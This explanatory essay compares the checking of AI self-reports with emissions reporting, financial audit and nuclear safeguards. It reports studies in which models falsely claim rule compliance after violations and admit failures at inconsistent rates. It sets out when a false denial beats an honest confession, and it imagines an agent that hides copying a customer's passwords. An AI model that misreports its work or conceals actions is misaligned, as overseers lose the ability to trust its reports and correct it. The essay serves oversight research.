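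People act on AI reports sooner than on emissions reports, which leaves less time to check them. An EU regulator has six months to find an error in an emissions report before the operator must surrender its allowances. A programmer may release new software minutes after an agent reports that the tests passed. To prevent harm, an automated check has to finish before the release.

Checkers also have little time to learn how a particular model behaves. A coal plant may run for decades, so its verifiers can learn which of its scales tend to drift. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released two successors by November. A model's record of honest reporting may be weak evidence that its replacement will report honestly, even if the developer trains both in the same way.

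Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20 times with the same procedure. The model had to reach a target number using each of four given numbers once. For example, it could reach 40 from 2, 3, 5 and 10 with 2 × 3 × 5 + 10. The model had already learned to admit failed attempts, but this stage of training rewarded only correct solutions.

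The 20 versions did about equally well at the task, solving between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which altered its tiny rounding errors, moved that share between 19% and 85%. A developer who looked only at the test scores would not have noticed the difference in admitted failures.

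A separate test suggests why. The researchers trained the model to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to say it. After further training, some versions never said it and others said it up to 90% of the time. When the researchers tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 versions still followed the rule perfectly after further training. Behavior without a clear rule seems to drift, which is a reason to train models explicitly to report honestly, as OpenAI did with confessions.

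Feng and colleagues also made the admissions more consistent by penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier behavior when it failed. The penalty made the small model somewhat worse at the task. In larger models, both the admissions and the test scores varied between training runs, so the contrast was less clear.

Models in the same family can also report very differently. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in realistic work settings, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had followed the rules after 12 of its 20 violations. The larger Gemma 4 31B did so after 4 of 20. Qwen 3.8 27B never did, though it committed only 10 violations.

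### Reporters that know more than their verifiers

An operator knows more than its verifier about what happened at the plant, but both understand how burning coal produces carbon dioxide. A person checking an AI system may not understand the work at all. For instance, a programmer can look up whether the tests ran but may be unable to judge the mathematics behind the program.

This weakens the argument for confessions, which depends on an honest confession being easier to verify than a lie. If the model's report lists no faults, the grader has to search the whole answer for them. Suppose an honest confession succeeds 90% of the time. Honesty is the better strategy if a false denial succeeds 50% of the time, but lying is better if the work is so difficult that a false denial succeeds 95% of the time.

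Verifiers who are wrong could also make a model less honest. Li and colleagues tested this with very hard questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, apparently believing it. When they trained the model to call those answers false, it lost most of its wider honesty about secret goals. Much of that honesty returned when they trained it to describe answers according to its own mistaken beliefs. By inference, a developer who "corrects" a model that is right may teach it to report what its checkers believe.

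A model may have an advantage in reporting on its own work. Barak and colleagues note that a model's confession can draw on the internal computation behind its answer, including parts it never wrote down. They haven't yet tested how much this improves confessions. A plant's operator can likewise disclose things that aren't in the coal records, but a verifier still needs a way to check those disclosures.

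### Carbon permits and nuclear treaties

Others have proposed borrowing from carbon markets and nuclear arms control to govern AI, but mainly to control what companies and countries do. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum website, 2026) proposes tradable permits for computing power. A regulator would cap the total computing power for high-stakes training runs, and developers would need permits for their share. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits.

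For a training run of 10 million chip-hours, a developer with a risk multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 8 million chip-hours, while one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 15 million. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

Christoph chose computing power because companies already meter and bill for it. He acknowledges that it does not measure harm, and that developers might split their training runs to stay under the threshold. The permits would not show whether a model's reports were true. They could encourage honest reporting only if the evaluators tested for honesty and lowered the multiplier for developers whose models did well.

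*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines nuclear safeguards for ways to verify treaties on AI chips. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declarations by measuring the material, verifying the layout of facilities and using surveillance equipment.

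These checks have worked well at declared sites. According to Baker, no country has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the standard safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that those safeguards missed.

IAEA inspectors can sometimes find signs of hidden activity at declared sites. In North Korea, they discovered that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed. After Iraq came close to building a bomb, governments strengthened the inspection system. Countries that accept the additional rules must give inspectors access to many more places, often at 24 hours' notice. The IAEA still depends heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to find secret sites.

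Later proposals develop the same distinction between declared and undeclared activity. Baker and colleagues want verifiers to confirm countries' stated uses of their AI chips, then look for undeclared chips or computing time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests rerunning parts of a declared training run in a data center that both sides trust. Under such a treaty, a country could account for every hour of chip time even if the models running on those chips wrote false summaries of their work.

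### Would another kind of inspection fit better?

Financial audit and nuclear safeguards each fit some AI self-reports better than emissions MRV does. The comparison in this table is an inference from how the three systems work:

| System | What checkers mainly examine | AI self-reports it suits | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions MRV | A yearly total, traced to meters and fuel records | Totals, such as the number of files changed | Most AI self-reports have no total |
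| Financial audit | Separate entries, compared with invoices and bank records | Claims about completed actions | An auditor may miss what nobody recorded |
| Nuclear safeguards | Declared material, plus signs of undeclared activity | Unreported rule-breaking | Inspectors know which materials to look for |

Financial audit is probably the closest match for an AI agent's reports of completed work. A company's accounts contain many separate transactions, much as an agent's log contains many separate commands. An auditor can confirm a balance directly with the bank, just as a checker can check with a website that it received a form. Besides matching records, an auditor has to judge estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. But the company usually pays its auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in emissions verification.

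Nuclear safeguards are a better model than emissions reporting for finding misconduct that an AI system doesn't report. A single secret facility can defeat the purpose of a treaty, even if every declared gram of uranium is accounted for. An agent could report 1,000 tasks accurately and leave out the one in which it copied a customer's passwords. Checkers should look for undeclared actions as well as confirm declared ones. Their search is harder than a nuclear inspector's in one respect, because uranium leaves physical traces while misconduct by an AI system can take almost any form.

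None of the three is a good model for checking an AI system's stated confidence or stated reasons. Stated confidence is more like a weather forecast, and checking stated reasons requires rerunning the system.
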